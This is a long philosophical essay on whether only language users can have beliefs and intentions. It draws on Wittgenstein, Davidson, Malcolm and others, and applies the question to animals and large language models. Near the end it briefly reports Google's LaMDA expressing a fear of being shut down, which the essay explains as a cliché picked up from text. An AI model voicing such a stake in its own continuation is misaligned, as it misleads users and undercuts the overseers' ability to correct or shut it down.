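# Whether only language users can have beliefs and intentions: Wittgenstein, Davidson and Brandom on attributing mental states

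## What the claim says and what it could settle

The language criterion is the claim, in the philosophy of mind, that only language users can have beliefs and intentions. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) made remarks in his later work that point towards it, and some of his followers hold strict versions of it. Donald Davidson (1917–2003) argued for it at length. Robert Brandom (born 1950) reaches a version of it from a theory of what speakers commit themselves to when they make claims. The debate was mostly about dogs, infants and imagined machines. Dogs and infants perceive, want things and act, but do not speak. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the opposite case, since they produce fluent text but lack much else that thinkers have had.

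René Descartes held a similar view in the seventeenth century. He called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports, and he concluded that animals do not think because this best explains why they never speak. But he accepted that infants think before they can talk. For him, speech was evidence of thought, but thought could exist without it, which the language criterion denies.

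### Belief, intention, content and attribution

A woman comes home after dark and flips the switch by the door. She wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on, which together explain why she flips it. The example is Davidson's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* uses it to introduce his account of action. Philosophers call states like these propositional attitudes. Each combines an attitude, such as believing, wanting or fearing, with a content, which a that-clause can usually express, as in "she believes that flipping the switch will turn on the light". The same content can go with different attitudes. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that a person can believe, hope or fear that it will rain soon.

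An intention also has a content, which we give by describing what the person intends to do. Suppose a woman intends to turn on the light, and doing so alerts a prowler outside. Turning on the light and alerting the prowler are one event under two descriptions, but she acted intentionally only under the first, because she did not know the prowler was there. Beliefs are just as sensitive to description. In Frankish's example, someone may think that Picasso was Spanish but, not knowing who painted *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, have no belief that its painter was Spanish. Much of the case for the language criterion starts from this sensitivity to description, since it is hard to see what in the behaviour of a creature without language could favour one description over another.

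To attribute an attitude to someone is to say that she has it. A neighbour does this when he sees the window light up and says "she wanted the light on". The attribution can be true even if no such sentence went through her head. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active in the mind at the moment, from dispositional ones, which a person keeps while thinking of something else. The language criterion applies to both.

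### What a necessary condition can and cannot do

In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies sets out the argument about animals. The first premise, the language criterion, is that anything with propositional attitudes has language. The second is that animals do not have language. The conclusion, which follows validly, is that animals do not have propositional attitudes.

The language criterion states a necessary condition for having beliefs and intentions. If the criterion is correct, a candidate that doesn't use language has no beliefs or intentions, but one that does use language might still lack them. Similarly, a rule that only citizens can vote excludes all non-citizens, but it doesn't establish that a particular citizen can vote, since he might be twelve years old.

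Roskies grants that animals lack language in Davidson's sense, which is the ability to speak, to express one's thoughts, and to understand the speech and attitudes of others. She notes, however, that certain birds and mammals have some linguistic abilities. Anyone who wants to credit the dog with beliefs therefore has to dispute the criterion itself. Someone who accepts the criterion still has to find out whether the chatbot is a language user. If it isn't, it has no beliefs, but if it is, the criterion doesn't settle whether it has any, so fluent speech alone can't justify crediting it with a mind.

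Roskies suspects that Davidson took language to be sufficient for thought as well as necessary. If it is sufficient, showing that a machine is a speaker would show that it thinks, but sufficiency is an additional premise that needs its own defence. The premise may also save little work, because Davidson held that nobody can work out what a speaker's words mean without working out what the speaker believes. Anyone who had shown that a machine was a speaker would therefore have had to work out many of its beliefs in the process.

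Glock, who calls this view lingualism in *Animal Minds*, restricts "language" to public languages such as English, so the inner brain code that some cognitive scientists postulate would not count. Lingualists base their case on what the concepts of belief and intention involve, not on discoveries about brains. The claim is compatible with animals having minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson denies that animals have thoughts but allows that they may have other kinds of mental life and that mental words can be useful for predicting what they do.

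### Three strengths of the claim

Davidson (1975) opens with a story about the philosopher Norman Malcolm's dog, which has chased a squirrel and stands barking at the wrong tree. Davidson finds it easy to say that the dog believes the squirrel is up there. He also notes a contrary intuition, that attributing beliefs and intentions to dogs seems anthropomorphic. Philosophers who side with the contrary intuition differ in what they claim about the dog.

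In its most radical form, the claim is that it makes no sense to attribute beliefs to creatures without language. A remark of Wittgenstein's comes close to this for one kind of case. Murphy's university notes, *Donald Davidson*, paraphrase him as holding that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects his master to beat him tomorrow. One natural explanation is that nothing a dog does would count as expecting a beating tomorrow, so the description cannot apply to him. The remark still allows the simpler attribution, so it is much narrower than the radical claim. The radical claim also has an awkward consequence. If "the dog believes that the squirrel is in the tree" is nonsense, then so is "the dog does not believe it", and those who make the claim can no longer conclude that dogs lack beliefs.

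The claim that those without language cannot have beliefs treats statements attributing beliefs to them as meaningful but false. *Animal Belief* (2000) states this version without qualification. It holds that having beliefs requires the ability to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in one's beliefs from a change in the world, and that both abilities require language.

A more cautious version of the claim is only that we could never confirm that creatures without language have beliefs. Couto (2022) thinks that this is all Davidson's arguments establish. Her example is a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner gets home. We say that Fido believes his owner is home. But if the owner is also the President of the United States and the tallest man in the neighbourhood, we could instead say that Fido believes the President is home, or that the tallest man in the neighbourhood is.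 Each attribution fits the wagging, and we cannot ask Fido which is right. Attributing a belief to him may be useful, just as it may be useful to say that a heat-seeking missile wants to hit its target, but on this view that does not show that Fido literally believes anything.

Couto can cite Davidson's own words, including his admission that he had given "not an argument, but a proposal". Her reading fits less well with the argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as his main one. Its premises are that believing requires the concept of belief and that this concept requires language, and its conclusion is that animals have no beliefs at all.

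An argument that we could never confirm a claim needs a further premise to show that the claim is false. Some critics accused Davidson of assuming that whatever nobody can verify does not exist, but he denied relying on that principle. Interpretationism would supply a suitable premise. It holds that a system has attitudes if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. If having a belief just is being correctly interpretable as having it, and nothing could favour one interpretation of Fido over its rivals, then there is no hidden fact about what Fido thinks. Someone who takes beliefs to be brain states has no reason to accept this step, and can say that Fido may have beliefs that we will never identify.

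The cautious version also applies differently to a chatbot than to Fido, who answers no questions. A chatbot can answer any number of questions about owners, presidents and tall men, but it remains in doubt whether its replies are speech.

### What a language model is

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a large language model, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris". A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers computes the function. Developers train the network to predict a vast body of human writing, changing the numbers to improve its predictions. To produce text, a surrounding program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the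 sequence, and runs the function again. The function does nothing until someone builds it into such a program. For this reason, Shanahan finds it reasonable to talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but misleading to talk of its beliefs.

Developers then train the model further to act as an assistant. In one common method, people judge its replies, and training shifts the model towards the replies they prefer. The chat program stores the conversation and feeds it all back with each new message, up to some limit, so that the model's replies can take earlier messages into account. Frankish's account, from the time of GPT-4, is about such chat systems. Many of the leading systems of late 2026 also accept images, and the program around the model can use its output to search the web, run code, change files or save notes for later use. The results return to the model as new input, and the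 cycle can repeat many times before a person looks at the outcome. People use "language model" for both the bare function and the whole system, but an argument about the passive function may not hold for a system that searches, acts and keeps records.

### Three senses of "language user"

A language model is in one sense a language user, because it produces well-formed text in English and many other languages. If that were enough, every language model would meet the criterion, and the criterion could settle nothing further about them. Few defenders of the criterion would accept that it is enough. Davidson discussed the question in an essay on Alan Turing's test, which counts a computer as thinking if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he replied that the test gives evidence that the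 machine has the syntax right, but no evidence about whether it means anything by the words.

The second sense of "using language" is meaning something by one's words, and philosophers disagree about whether language models do this. When a person says "the bank is closed", their intention often settles whether they mean a lender or a riverside path. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models cannot have intentions of this kind, even tacit ones, and so their outputs have no meaning. The paper also reports opposing views. Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument for or against the claim that models can have the lightweight intentions that meaning may need. Cappelen and Dever hold that meaning and reference do not require attitudes.

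This disagreement affects what the language criterion can do. If meaning requires intentions, we cannot find out whether a model is a language user without finding out whether it has intentions, which is one of the two things we wanted the criterion to help us decide. If Cappelen and Dever are right, we could first establish that a model's words have meaning. The model might then pass the criterion, but whether it has beliefs would still be an open question.

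"Language user" can also mean someone who is answerable for what she says. When the woman in the doorway tells her neighbour that the light is on, he can ask her how she knows, correct her if the bulb has blown, and hold her to what follows from her claim. Frankish draws a related distinction between saying and asserting. He grants that language models say things, in a loose sense, but denies that they assert, advise or warn. He thinks they make moves in a game of producing suitable replies, much as a chess program makes moves in chess. If being a language user requires assertion, and Frankish has described the systems correctly, they cannot have beliefs or intentions under the language criterion.

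So the same system passes easily if the test is producing well-formed text, is in dispute if the test is meaning, and fails on at least one account if the test is answerability. Defenders of the criterion normally intend the second test, on which a language user must mean something by words. Answerability still matters because Brandom counts it as part of what meaning something takes. Davidson appeals instead to a history of dealings with other speakers and with the objects they talk about. The criterion as stated is compatible with both accounts.

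### Permissive theories that still require language

Commentators often describe Davidson and Brandom as permissive about minds, and they are in one respect, since neither excludes a machine because of what it is made of. Frankish places Davidson with Daniel Dennett among the "shallow" theorists, who treat beliefs as patterns in what a whole system is disposed to do and make no demands on its internal structure. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, cite Davidson and Dennett for interpretationism, and argue that on this view the way language models refer to new things is evidence that they have beliefs, desires and intentions. Brandom also ties attitudes to what others can attribute, through a practice he calls scorekeeping, in which people keep track of what speakers have committed themselves to.

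Davidson and Brandom both hold that belief requires language. Roskies finds this hard to square with the rest of Davidson's theory, because he would attribute beliefs to a silent person based on behaviour but refuses to do so for a dog whose behaviour also makes sense in the light of beliefs and desires. Whether or not his reasons were good, the fact that Davidson was an interpretationist does not show that he would have credited a chatbot with beliefs. Frankish, following Dennett, attributes to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, because the attribution predicts its answers, but he also holds that ChatGPT has never asserted that Balzac was married there or anywhere else. Dennett's theory allows ChatGPT to have the belief without asserting anything, but Brandom's does not, since he explains believing through the commitments that a speaker takes on in asserting. Davidson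 would first ask whether ChatGPT means anything by "Balzac".

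## Wittgenstein on what can be said of creatures without language

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (2009; first published 1953) contains only a few remarks on what animals can think, and none of them amounts to the claim that only language users can have beliefs and intentions. In one remark he attributes a belief to a dog without qualification. In others he declines to attribute particular beliefs, fears and pretences to it. His reasons depend on what he calls a criterion.

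### Criteria, symptoms and definitions

A criterion, in Wittgenstein's sense, is something a person says or does that counts, by the rules for a word, as grounds for applying the word to them. In §269, for example, being unable to do anything with a word is a criterion for not understanding it, and giving it the wrong meaning is a criterion for only thinking one understands it. Knowing that these things bear on understanding is part of knowing what "understand" means, not something people discovered by research.

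A symptom is also evidence, but we have to learn from experience that it goes with the thing in question. In §354, Wittgenstein gives the example of a falling barometer, which is a symptom of rain. People could discover this connection only because they could already tell when it was raining by seeing the drops and feeling the wet. For Wittgenstein, seeing and feeling are not mere symptoms, even though they too can mislead us, because when they mislead us about rain in particular, this "rests on a definition". A man who feels drops from a neighbour's sprinkler may wrongly think that it is raining. His mistake is about rain only because feeling drops has a place in what we mean by "rain".

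Despite the word "definition", a criterion usually does not guarantee what it is a criterion of, in the way that being an unmarried man guarantees being a bachelor. Groaning is a criterion of pain, but actors groan without being in pain. Wittgenstein imagines describing a psychological experiment, with the apparatus, the questions and the subject's replies, and then adding that it was a scene in a play. The description is the same, but we no longer take the replies to express what the subject thinks. People can also be in pain and keep quiet. Groaning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for pain, but it justifies us in saying that someone is in pain unless there is a reason for doubt. Often there is no such reason. When a nurse reports that a patient is groaning, for example, the doctor can order more painkillers without first asking whether the groans are genuine. Interpreters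 still disagree about whether the actor meets the criterion for pain or only appears to.

### The remarks on animals

In §25, Wittgenstein rejects the explanation, given by Descartes and others, that animals do not talk because they do not think. He replies that animals "simply do not talk" or, more precisely, that they do not use language, except in its most primitive forms. He regards giving orders, asking questions, telling stories and chatting as part of human natural history, just like walking and eating.

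In §25 of the Philosophical Investigations, Wittgenstein objects to treating thought as something complete before speech, whose absence would explain why animals don't talk, but he does not say whether animals think. He finds a similar picture of thought in Augustine. In §32 he says Augustine describes a child learning to talk as if it had arrived in a foreign country already having a language, just not the local one.

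In §250, Wittgenstein asks why a dog can't simulate pain and jokes that it may be too honest. Perhaps someone could train a dog to howl on particular occasions when nothing hurts, but "the right surroundings" for real simulation would still be missing. A boy who fakes a stomach ache has those surroundings: he has a test that morning, he knows what his mother will do if she believes him, and he recovers once the bus has gone. The trained dog may howl just as convincingly, but nothing else in its life makes the howl an attempt to deceive. Wittgenstein treats people in the same way, writing in §638 that if a man intended for a moment to pretend he was unwell, that required an antecedent context. He does not rule out an animal whose life supplied such a context, though he says that lying is a language-game, an activity in which words have a use, and that it has to be learned.

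In §357 Wittgenstein turns to inner speech. We do not say that a dog "possibly" talks to itself, since we don't treat this as an open question. He asks whether that is because we know the dog's mind so well. One might say so, he answers, since to see the behaviour of a living being is to see its mind. But he does not watch his own behaviour to find out whether he is talking to himself. Still, he adds, it makes sense to say that he is talking to himself only because he behaves in certain ways. Presumably he means that he also talks aloud and can tell others afterwards what he was saying to himself. The dog does neither, so the description has nothing in its behaviour to apply to.

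Just before the remark about the beating, Wittgenstein asks whether someone who has not learned a language can have certain memories. He answers that such a person cannot have linguistic memories, wishes or fears (§649). In the remark itself (§650), he notes that we describe a dog as afraid of a beating, but not as afraid of a beating tomorrow. He then asks "Why not?" and leaves the reader to answer. Murphy's notes, which present Davidson's work as a defence of the remark, have "expects" where Wittgenstein has "afraid".

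Wittgenstein's fullest remark on the subject opens what earlier editions of the *Philosophical Investigations* printed as Part II. The 2009 editors, Peter Hacker and Joachim Schulte, call this text *Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment* and warn that it is work in progress, so its exact wording is a less reliable guide to his view. "A dog believes his master is at the door", Wittgenstein writes, without qualification. He then asks whether the dog can also believe that his master will come the day after tomorrow. He asks what the dog cannot do here and how he himself does it, and has no ready reply. People can expect a visitor on Thursday without reciting anything, which counts against the natural reply that he says the words "the day after tomorrow" to himself.

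In the same remark he says he can imagine an animal angry, fearful, sad, joyful or startled, but not hopeful. He says that only those who have mastered the use of a language can hope, because the ways hope shows itself are modifications of a complicated form of life, the shared activities and reactions within which words have their use. He compares the concept of hope to a concept for some feature of human handwriting, which does not apply to beings that do not write.

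If an attribution is nonsense, it seems that we cannot deny it either. The comparison with handwriting helps with this difficulty. We can truly say that a horse does not have slanting handwriting, provided we mean only that it has no handwriting, not that its handwriting is upright. In the same way, we can say that the dog does not fear tomorrow's beating without implying that he has thought about it and feels calm.

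### Contents that behaviour can express

Wittgenstein accepts that a dog can believe his master is at the door, and the dog's behaviour is enough to make sense of this: he runs to the door, whines, wags his tail, and stops short when a stranger comes in. But nothing a dog ordinarily does would distinguish believing that his master will come the day after tomorrow from believing that he will come next week, or from having no belief on the matter. A person can show the difference by marking a calendar, buying food for two, or saying "see you on Thursday". So creatures without language can have beliefs, but only those their behaviour can express. They can also have intentions, since in §647 Wittgenstein gives a cat stalking a bird as a natural expression of intention. When he says in §360 that we say only of human beings, and what is like them, that they think, he requires a likeness to human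 beings but does not mention speech.

Suppose a man beats his dog every Friday and the dog hides every Thursday night. The dog may fear tomorrow's beating, or it may simply have come to find Thursday nights frightening. If it also came out of hiding whenever the man packed a suitcase for a Friday trip, and hid on a Tuesday when he had moved the beating to Wednesday, we would begin to have reason to use the word "tomorrow" in describing its fear. Wittgenstein's remarks indicate what sort of behaviour would count, but how much of it animals show is a matter for observation.

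Hope does not fit this pattern so well, because Wittgenstein does accept a language requirement for hope, whatever its content. But he allows that the dog can fear an imminent beating, and it is not obvious why the same dog could not hope for a scrap about to fall from the table. Perhaps hoping involves dwelling on an outcome and knowing that it may not come, in ways that only talk can show. He does not argue for this, and someone who accepts his account of belief could reasonably reject what he says about hope.

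### Malcolm: thinking that something is so, and having the thought

Norman Malcolm, a leading defender of Wittgenstein in America according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*, drew a stricter line in "Thoughtless Brutes" (1973). In his version of the barking dog story, a cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a nearby maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm accepts our saying that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, but objects if we add that the dog had the thought that the cat went up the oak.

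The difference between thinking something and having the thought occur to you is easiest to see in people. A woman who flips the switch by her door thinks that it will turn on the light, but it would usually be false to say that the thought "this switch will turn on the light" occurred to her. It might have occurred to her if the bulb had failed the night before. Wittgenstein makes a related point about meaning in §§692–693. A teacher who gives a pupil a rule for continuing a series of numbers can truly say that he meant the pupil to write a certain number at the hundredth place, even though he never thought of that place. One criterion for his having meant it is that he had mastered the arithmetic and taught it in the usual way.

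Malcolm was criticizing Descartes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Malcolm on the point, Descartes denied animals "thought" in the sense of thoughts that one entertains, brings to mind or is suddenly struck by. Malcolm agrees that animals have no thoughts of this kind. He ties having thoughts so closely to language that he considers it senseless even to conjecture that an animal might have them. But he denies that feeling, perceiving and wanting always involve having thoughts, so he can agree with Descartes about thoughts without concluding that animals are machines.

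Malcolm therefore holds the language criterion in its most radical form for thoughts that occur to someone, but not at all for beliefs. His distinction also differs from the one between active and dormant beliefs. The dog's belief about the oak is active, because it keeps him barking there, but on Malcolm's view it still isn't a thought the dog has had.

Having a thought may not require words. A chess player may suddenly see that her queen is in danger and move it before she has put anything into words, and we would naturally say that the danger struck her. Malcolm can reply that she could have told us what struck her, and that we rely on such reports to tell this case from one in which she moved by habit. That supports his claim about how we use the phrase "had the thought", but it is less clear whether it shows that nothing similar happens in the dog when he suddenly stops barking and looks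 across at the maple.

### Hacker: the limits of expression

Hacker has also written at length on thought himself, in *The Intellectual Powers* (2013), which studies it as a part of human nature. He holds that the limits of thought are the limits of its possible expression, so a creature can think only what its repertoire of behaviour would allow it to express. A dog can believe that his master is at the door, because he can express that belief by what he does there, but he can't believe that his master will be back on Thursday week, because he has no way of expressing it.

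Hacker's principle would be absurd without the word "possible", because people can think things they never express. A prisoner who tells his interrogators nothing still knows where his friends are hiding, and he could say where if he chose to. The expression also need not be in words, so the principle is weaker than the language criterion. It requires language only for contents that nothing except words could express. Dates, proofs and remote history are plausible examples, and they make up a large part of what adults think about.

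It is harder to say what counts as possible. A man completely paralysed by a stroke can no longer express anything, but he may well be thinking about Thursday. A defender of the principle will say that he learned to talk about days of the week and the paralysis only prevents him from using what he learned, whereas the dog never learned it. This seems right, but it makes the principle depend on a distinction between an ability that is blocked and one that was never there. That distinction is clear for a stroke patient but less clear for an infant a week before her first words, who understands some of what her parents say and cannot yet answer.

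### Glock's case for simple thoughts

In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Hans-Johann Glock (2000) defends the view that animals can have thoughts of a simple kind, which he attributes to common sense and to Wittgenstein. He defends it against lingualism, which denies that animals have any thoughts. The view lies between lingualism and mentalism, which holds that animal thoughts differ from ours only in degree, because animals take in different things through their senses.

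He defends this intermediate view by answering the lingualists' arguments, most of which go back to Davidson. According to one argument, a dog can believe that the cat is in the oak only if it has the concepts of a cat and of an oak, and concepts require language. One reply is that the dog doesn't need a concept for every word we use to report its belief, since the words are ours. Another is that having a concept is an ability to sort things, which a creature may have without words. A dog that chases cats of every size and colour but ignores rabbits can sort cats from rabbits. It is doubtful that the dog can sort oaks from other trees, so "the cat is up there" may report its belief better than "the cat is in the oak".

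Sorting alone is a weak test of whether a creature has concepts, because a coin machine sorts coins. A better test would require that the creature can get things wrong and adjust, as the dog does when he sniffs the trunk, finds no scent and moves on. Which concepts animals count as having depends on the details of the test, and there is a dispute about what Glock's criteria allow. Glock argues that animals can act for reasons. Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, notes that this argument relies on an "objectivist" theory, on which a reason for acting is typically a fact about the situation, such as there being food in the bowl. An animal can then act for that reason without having any thoughts about its own mind. Glock denies, however, that animals can conceive of reasons as reasons. Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, argues that they can, by applying Glock's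 own criteria for having a concept to the concepts of a reason and of an intention. If Niederl is right, Glock has to tighten his criteria or accept that animals can conceive of reasons as reasons.

Keil also describes Glock as holding that human and animal minds differ only in degree. This fits awkwardly with Glock's 2000 paper, which attributes that view to the mentalists. Either way, Glock denies that simple beliefs require language.

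*Logic and the boundaries of animal mentality*, a chapter in a volume honouring Glock, places the boundary at logical concepts, which English expresses with words such as "not", "or" and "if". Children master these concepts in their second or third year, but according to the chapter no animal has yet been shown to do so. An ancient story, usually credited to the Stoic Chrysippus, illustrates how hard it is to settle such a claim from behaviour. A hunting dog reaches a place where three paths meet, sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog may have reasoned that the quarry took one of the three paths, and not the first or the second, so it must have taken the third. Or he may simply have tried the next path after finding no scent on the first two. We would have less doubt about the reasoning of someone who could say "it must be this one, then".

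### Grounds for a belief and the belief itself

All these positions depend on what behaviour can express, so they face the objection already raised about Fido, that a limit on our grounds for attributing beliefs is not a limit on what a creature can believe. The objection is natural if one thinks of beliefs as inner causes. In *Do Animals have beliefs*, Stich sketches a theory of this kind, which he presents as implicit in everyday talk. It postulates two kinds of functional state, beliefs and desires, which we identify by their causes and effects. Going without food, for example, produces a desire for food, which usually grows stronger with time. If a hungry dog also believes that there is a meaty bone somewhere, the belief and the desire together can produce a further desire to go and get it. In principle, a dog could have such a state without it ever affecting what he does, so he might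 fear tomorrow's beating even if nothing he did could express that fear.

Wittgensteinians reply first that they are not reducing belief to behaviour. Wittgenstein asks whether "I noticed that he was out of humour" is a report about the man's behaviour or his state of mind, and answers that it is both, "about the one via the other". In the same way, someone who says that the sky looks threatening is talking about both the present sky and the coming rain. Wittgenstein adds in §353 that asking how one could verify a statement is a way of asking what one means by it, and that the answer is "a contribution to the grammar of the proposition". How a statement is verified need not be all there is to its meaning. But if nothing would count for or against the claim that the dog fears tomorrow's beating, the objector has to explain what the claim is.

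The objector may say that the dog has the same fear as a person who dreads tomorrow. Wittgenstein considers this kind of answer in §§350–351. The sentence "It is 5 o'clock on the sun" may call up a picture, such as a grandfather clock showing five, but we fix the time of day by the sun's position as seen from places on the earth, so the words have no use on the sun itself. The word "same" doesn't help until we know what would make the dog's fear the same as the person's. Insisting that the dog either has the fear or doesn't is no help either. Wittgenstein says of a similar argument in §352 that it gives us a picture without showing how to apply it.

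This is a good reply to someone who relies only on the word "same". But Stich sketches a theory of what a belief is, and if that theory is sound, the reply does not refute it. The two views often agree about cases, because a functional state that concerned tomorrow in particular would normally make some difference to what the dog was disposed to do, and a Wittgensteinian could count that difference as an expression of that state.

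Suppose researchers find a pattern of brain activity that occurs in people when, and only when, they dread something on the following day. Then they find the same pattern in dogs that show no outward sign of dread. For a Wittgensteinian, the pattern is a symptom of dread, as a falling barometer is a symptom of rain. The researchers established the correlation by relying on what people say and do, so it is no evidence about creatures to which those criteria do not apply. But people have extended other words because of what they discovered. We are willing to say that it rained on a planet where nobody ever felt wet, because we learned what rain is made of. Wittgenstein says in §354 that there is a fluctuation between criteria and symptoms. If brain research ever explained dread as well as chemistry explains rain, people might come to use the pattern as a criterion, and it is not clear that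 they would be making a mistake about what "dread" means.

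## Strict Wittgensteinian verdicts on machines and language models

Wittgenstein died before anyone had built a machine that could hold a conversation, and he left only a few remarks on whether machines can think. The harshest is in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933–34, where he compares the question to asking whether a number has a colour, which examining numbers more closely would not answer. On this comparison, the claim that a machine thinks is nonsense rather than false.

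Wittgenstein's later remarks are less decided, as Penco (2024) points out in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*. He does not say in either §359 or §360 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that machines cannot think. In §359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and replies by asking whether we should call the human body such a machine, since it comes as close as possible to being one. In §360 an imagined speaker protests that a machine surely cannot think, and Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. He says that we apply the word "think" only to human beings and what is like them, but adds that we also apply it to dolls and perhaps even to ghosts, and he tells us to regard the word as an instrument.

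In §281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein writes that we can say only of a living human being, and of what "resembles (behaves like)" one, that it has sensations, sees, hears or is conscious. He does not list believing or intending. This matters for chatbots because typed words are a poor replacement for the groans and winces that are criteria for pain, but a historian who believes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv may show it only in speech or writing.

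### When the only behaviour is text

A strict Wittgensteinian thinks that a background of everyday human activity is part of what makes it right to talk of someone's beliefs at all, even when text is enough to tell us what those beliefs are. Suppose two chess players have written to each other for thirty years without meeting. Each knows from the letters what the other thinks about openings, politics and the neighbours, and takes for granted that the other eats breakfast, reads the news and walks to the postbox. If one of them learned that a chatbot had written the other's letters, the text would be the same, but he could no longer take any of that daily life for granted.

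Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that Wittgenstein leaves open what "resembles" and "behaves like" cover. Shanahan describes chatbots as very human-like in their command of language but otherwise stranger than a bee, an octopus or a cat, because we share a bodily life and an ancestry with those animals.

*Analysing the case for ChatGPT's Intentionality* tries to apply the criteria for belief directly. We can say that someone holds a belief if they act in ways that would be rational only if they held it, or if they consistently speak up for it, and we expect an explanation when they act against it. When asked about its biggest fear and desire, a chatbot based on GPT-4 replied that it had none. A customised version, set up to simulate a conscious machine, at first said it had desires, but after a few more questions it admitted that it was generating its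 answers from patterns in data. The paper attributes this to the developers' restrictions, and treats the chatbot's lack of memory between conversations as a bigger obstacle.

Asking a chatbot about its own fears is a poor test, however, because developers can train it to give whichever answer they prefer. A better test is whether its answers and choices on other subjects fit together. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to single decision problems. It finds that belief attributions predict the behaviour of highly capable models well, though early models did not always fit the description. It leaves open whether this justifies the word "belief". Someone who regards "believe" as an instrument should give this predictive success some weight, but the word can be useful for predicting a model's behaviour without being literally true of the model.

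### The form-of-life argument

The premises of the strict argument against language models are that words such as "believe" and "intend" have their use within a form of life, and that a language model takes no part in one. The conclusion is that these words do not apply to a language model, so "the chatbot believes that it is raining" makes no more sense than a sentence about the colour of a number.

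Philosophers disagree about whether Wittgenstein's work supports arguments against artificial intelligence. Penco lists Stuart Shanker, Thomas Fuchs and Hubert Dreyfus, who held that nobody can program a form of life, among those who use it this way. On the other side, Neumayer suggested in 1986 that our dealings with robots may bring them into our form of life, and Juliet Floyd has traced the influence that Wittgenstein and Turing had on each other. Penco sides with Neumayer and Floyd, partly because Wittgenstein rejected the idea that thinking is a hidden process accompanying speech and described it instead as operating with signs. *Wittgenstein and AI (Volume I)*, part of a two-volume collection edited by Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2024), likewise aims to trace and suggest Wittgensteinian influences in current AI research.

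#### Does belief require taking part?

For the argument to work, its first step must mean that "believe" applies only to those who take part in the form of life themselves. The weaker claim, that people use the word in the course of a shared life, is easy to accept, but it is true of every word and doesn't restrict what a word applies to. Sailors and fishermen, for example, use the word "tide" in the course of their shared life, and it applies to the sea, which takes no part in that life.

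Wittgenstein's dog is a problem for the stronger claim, since he has beliefs but does not make promises, give reports or argue. A defender can reply that the dog still has a life close to ours, since he gets hungry, sleeps in the house and is glad when people come home. Fuchs holds a similar view, that only living beings feel or think. But the argument then depends on whether a believer has to be alive, rather than on whether it shares our ways of using words.

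Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, calls this the biological objection and denies that Wittgenstein accepted it. He cites §284, where Wittgenstein says that we cannot see how a stone could have sensations, but that when we look at a wriggling fly, pain "seems able to get a foothold". To someone who objects that the difference between the living and the dead cannot come simply from how they move, Wittgenstein suggests that this is a case of the transition from quantity to quality. Sunday Grève takes him to mean that enough lifelike behaviour makes the difference, and that being alive is not a further requirement. Wittgenstein also says in §284 that all our reactions to the living and the dead are different, which Fuchs could cite in his favour.

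Sunday Grève thinks that something has a mind only if its behaviour belongs to a form of life, meaning a pattern of activity with a history and surroundings. Lifelike behaviour on one occasion is not enough, because a skilfully worked puppet can produce that. He imagines that people and humanoid robots had always lived together in roughly equal numbers, and that for thousands of years nobody noticed any difference. Their words for mental states would have developed to cover both groups, so finding silicon in some heads would give neither group a good reason to deny that the other had minds. He argues that our own words also developed when people knew almost nothing about brains. If a friend's head popped open over dinner and was full of wires, and the friend calmly explained the situation, we would not conclude that the friend had never been conscious.

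John Searle thought we should conclude something like this, and that the robot would turn out to be an ingenious dummy. People also used the word "gold" long before they knew about atoms, and we still say that a metal with the wrong atoms is not gold, however much it looks like it. If words for mental states work the same way, our ancestors' ignorance of brains does not show that brains are irrelevant. Sunday Grève can answer that we have never used words for mental states to pick out a kind of stuff, and the case of the friend at dinner is some evidence for this.

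Even if he is right, this gives us little reason to attribute a mind to a chatbot. His robots sweat, get drunk, sleep and go through puberty, and he says he set the bar this high on purpose. But this is the standard for having a human kind of mind. He thinks that when we say a dog is afraid, we attribute to it a state that resembles human fear, not human fear with something missing. Someone could likewise say that a chatbot has states that resemble human beliefs, but would then have to explain how close the resemblance must be.

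#### Does a language model take part?

Wittgenstein's examples of language-games in §23 include making up a story, translating, cracking a joke and solving a problem in applied arithmetic. People now use chatbots for all of these, so anyone who says that a language model takes no part in them needs to distinguish taking part in an activity from supplying material for it.

Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that people's use of language leaves patterns in what they write, and that a model captures these patterns well enough to produce text that makes sense to readers. But in Wittgenstein's sense the use of words goes far beyond the relations between words in a body of text, because people use them while doing things in the world. They compare language to a glove that the movements of many hands have shaped. When a model produces text, we seem to see a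 living hand, but the glove is empty and moves under electronic control. One of their examples is LaMDA, a Google system that described a deep fear of being shut down and convinced an engineer that it was sentient. They point out that a computer's fear of being shut down is an old cliché, familiar from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

This explanation of what LaMDA produced is convincing, and it removes one reason for attributing fear to LaMDA. But it isn't yet a reason to deny that a model has beliefs. A physiologist might explain every movement of a speaker's mouth without mentioning the speaker's beliefs, and the speaker would still have them.

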